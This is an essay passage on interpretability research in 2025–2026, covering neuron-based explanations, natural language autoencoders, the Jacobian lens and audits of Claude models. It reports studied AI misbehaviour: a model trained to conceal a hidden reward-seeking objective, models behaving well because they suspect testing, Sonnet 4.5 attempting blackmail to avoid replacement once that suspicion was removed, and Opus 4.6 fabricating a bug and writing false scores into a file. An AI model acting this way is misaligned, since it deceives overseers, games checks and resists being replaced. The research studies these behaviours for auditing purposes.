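Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thought the publication might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. In his essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he was more cautious, warning that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows. *I Can See Everything* noted that the excitement came largely from OpenAI staff who did not work on interpretability, and quoted an observer saying that researchers in the field, including Gao, found the essay only "fine".

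Nanda told readers the work was interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. This objection is hard to answer by inspection, because a determined observer can usually find something that a handful of images share. A proposed meaning therefore needs to predict new cases. The V-shape reading does, but auditing only whether a neuron has a main job does not test every description that way.

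Cammarata would reply that a neuron often seems polysemantic only because the observer has not yet found a good explanation for it. In a leading language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr".

Nanda's other objection, which would apply even if the 90% were exact, is that understanding part of neurons' behavior does not guarantee a complete picture, and that harmless neurons can combine to do something dangerous. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2% to 4% is 65,000 to 131,000 poles. Cammarata expects the remaining work to get easier as more neurons are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbors could be doing. He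 calls the idea that this work might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

Clean neurons would still leave superposition in the residual stream. Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons all write to a stream with 5,120 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap. The essay also covers MLPs more fully than attention. Dan Balsam of Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, expects researchers to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but proposes other methods for the residual stream and attention.

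### What neurons add to the output

Others had returned to neurons before Cammarata. In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, used AI to describe every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. In 2025 its researchers reported that circuits made of neurons, which don't require training a dictionary or a transcoder, can be about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, and steering these neurons could change the answer.

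In November 2026, Goodfire published a companion paper to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. They group a neuron's activations into "modes" according to the circuits involved, and allow a neuron to have several. For example, one neuron fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. They also compare neurons with random directions and test whether a description helps predict when a neuron will fire. Both checks address the worry that people can find a meaning in anything.

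In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a member of Anthropic's fellowship program, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic tested the case against neurons by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases.

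They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, so this figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. As earlier researchers had found, facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

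The practical results were mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the two researchers chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added, without any training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behavior that someone had hidden in a model by further training. They also helped the pair test "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of these methods appeared only to hide it. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples, much as SAEs had in DeepMind's test.

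## The debate over safety value and audits of deployed models, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's team reported that simple probes had beaten SAEs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much more hopeful forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He bet that within 5 to 10 years researchers could examine a leading model much as doctors examine a patient with an MRI scan. The scan would have a high chance of finding many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

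Amodei feared that this would come too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He asked for more researchers, for rules that make companies disclose how they test models, and for limits on chip exports to China, which might give researchers another year or two. He opposed a law mandating scans, since nobody yet knew what it should require.

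His main evidence was the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and circuits such as the one linking Dallas to Austin. He conceded that even a full list of features and circuits would leave a gap between theory and practical value.

### The critics

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in May with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers. They argued that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, so if a paragraph could explain its behavior, developers could probably build a far smaller model that behaved the same way. A readable explanation therefore has to leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, where safety failures often occur.

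They also judged the field's returns so far to be "roughly nonexistent". Besides saliency maps and SAEs, they cited DeepMind's 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. After months of work, the researchers found components involved in one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. Hendrycks had helped develop one such method, representation engineering, which identifies and changes properties such as honesty in a model's activations.

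The argument about size is a strong objection to complete reverse-engineering, but a weaker one when an auditor has only one question, such as whether a model has recognized a test, because the answer may fit in a sentence. Representation engineering also reads and changes activations, so the essay is an argument for one way of looking inside models over another.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with Amodei. In 2022 he had hoped that a model could not hide deceptive thoughts from auditors. He now thought that neither interpretability nor behavioral tests would lead to highly reliable safeguards against an AI much more capable than people. He argued that people who distrusted behavioral tests because a deceptive model can say anything were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers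 to check the results against. To rule out deception, researchers would also have to know whether understanding 90% of a model is enough or whether they need to understand 99.99%.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarized Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead", but Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of defense among several. A probe that needs little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to an AI that reads the model's written reasoning. If two checks run on every case, each misses 20% of the dangerous ones, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. A tool that reads activations can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than one that reads text.

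### A planted objective

Amodei had also cited an exercise in which teams looked for a fault that colleagues had put into a model. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had run this version of Olah's auditing game on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for instance, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

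According to Amodei, several teams worked out what was wrong, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The tools were therefore useful but apparently not essential.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI investigator later in 2025. The investigator could talk to the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. It could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but it failed with an SAE trained without them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raised the concern that an SAE trained on the invented documents may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating training text. A real model might have a bad objective that no single document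 explains.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z.
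- The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training minimizes the average of

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning a higher reward when its description leads to a more accurate reconstruction. The team reported the result as the share of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

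This objective does not reward true descriptions, or even readable ones. The two models could develop a private code in which "purple Tuesday" means the user speaks Russian. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from readable text. To test for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

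To produce the summaries, the team had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and they admitted that this prompt was leading. NLA descriptions may read like reports of thoughts partly because the verbalizer learned to write that way. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it can guess at things the activation does not encode.

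It invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For a couplet about a rabbit, it quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text. Such errors were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Claims were more often true when they concerned a text's general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several positions. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar check for claims about the model's reasoning.

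Researchers can sometimes find other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions treated the user as a Russian speaker before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are good confirmation because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable.

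### NLAs and the planted objective

The team then gave an AI investigator, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same altered version of Haiku and an NLA trained only on general text. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found an NLA description that mentioned known biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

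An auditor can repeat a cheap investigation. If each run independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. But failed runs also produce reports, so someone has to identify which reports are correct.

The test was also easier than a real audit because the team read activations from a layer where colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never connected them to reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

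When investigators could search the pretraining text, they often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. On a separate set of deliberately misaligned models, tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped an AI auditor, but the auditor did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, so results from one planted objective may not carry over to another.

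### Suspicions that models do not write down

Auditors of a model meant for release have no planted answer to find, and the model may recognize that they are testing it. Developers mainly notice this evaluation awareness when a model writes about it. Anthropic used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 had not stated.

In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

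Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by sampling 50 positions from each response and counting the response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested there. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

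The exact percentages mean little because they depend on how many positions the team sampled. If each description had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 22% of responses would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes random mistakes an unlikely explanation, but text that resembles a benchmark could still make mistakes more likely.

The team therefore varied how convincing the tests were to see whether the measure changed. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several differences were small enough to be noise. In another check, the team steered the model toward or away from evaluation awareness, and the measure rose and fell as expected. This check is less informative because the researchers added the steering direction at every layer, including the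 one the NLA reads, so the NLA may only have detected what they had put there.

On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing. The positions the team sampled usually fell outside the short passage in which the model mentioned the test. The team regards the measure as a way to compare evaluations, not as an estimate of how often a model believes it is being tested.

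### Steering away the suspicion

If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, its test results do not reliably predict how it will behave in real use. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering directions calculated from contrasting prompts to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results in those tests had depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested.

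In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more specific version of the experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if a number at an earlier layer changed slightly. Gurnee's team averaged these tables over 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens then gives

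lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

The averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a user asks the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. There, the activation for "spider" makes the model write "8". Over a thousand other texts, the same activation is more likely to lead to the word "spider", so the lens lists "spider".

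### The global workspace

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. They compare it to the global workspace in the human brain. According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes run unconsciously, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared store that the other processes can read.

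Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests this comparison. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that all four answers depend on the same representation. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, but its accuracy on multi-step problems fell to nearly zero.

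In another experiment, Gurnee's team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. A well-practiced skill can bypass the J-space, and the team acknowledged that well-practiced misbehavior might too, so auditors who rely on the J-space could miss it. The lens also covers only concepts that the model writes as a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

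These results concern what the J-space does in the model. Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Blackmail without the suspicion

As Sonnet 4.5 processed the blackmail scenario, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. The team removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and related words, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

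| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model still refused in 167 of the 180 altered runs, often arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation, so its suspicion was only one cause of its good behavior. The 7% is a poor estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real office, because the scenario was still contrived and removing words such as "experiment" and "scenario" may also disturb other reasoning. The zero in the ordinary test matters more to a developer, because it gave no sign of a tendency that appeared once the suspicion was gone.

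### From audits to incidents

The lens can also help investigators distinguish a mistake from a deception. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and then invented one. The lens listed "panic" at the point where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything deceptive. In another case, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system the scores measured. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

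Lindsey wanted internal evidence of this kind about the 2026 attacks on real computer systems, but a list of words may not settle what a model was "thinking". In the blackmail scenario, "fake" meant that the situation was staged, while in the case of the invented bug it referred to the model's own fabrication. If "fake" appeared in the lens's output during an attack on a real company, the model might be deceiving someone, or it might have mistaken the company for part of a simulation. These problems have different remedies, and investigators would need the transcript and further experiments to tell which one had occurred.

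NLA descriptions are more specific, but each takes about 500 tokens to generate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are commonly longer. Investigators would have to choose which passages to examine and could miss an important one.

### What outsiders can check

The success rates with NLAs, the awareness measured in Opus 4.6 and the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 all come from Anthropic. Other researchers can send prompts to Claude but cannot read or change its activations, and sometimes they cannot reproduce the behavior under study. In one experiment, Anthropic's team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. It gave odd numbers more often when the team used an edited NLA description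 to steer it toward treating the reward as a penalty. But the original behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Anthropic released code for both tools, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the methods on models other than Claude. Training an NLA is expensive but possible outside the largest companies. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. A researcher named Chalnev had independently developed a very similar pair of models, which is some evidence that the idea does not depend on anything peculiar to Claude.

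Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the workspace research, and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory that inspired the research, so they were well placed to question the comparison with the brain. Nanda, who works for a competitor, replicated some of the findings on an open model. His replication supports the method but cannot confirm what happened inside Sonnet 4.5 in the 13 runs that ended in blackmail.
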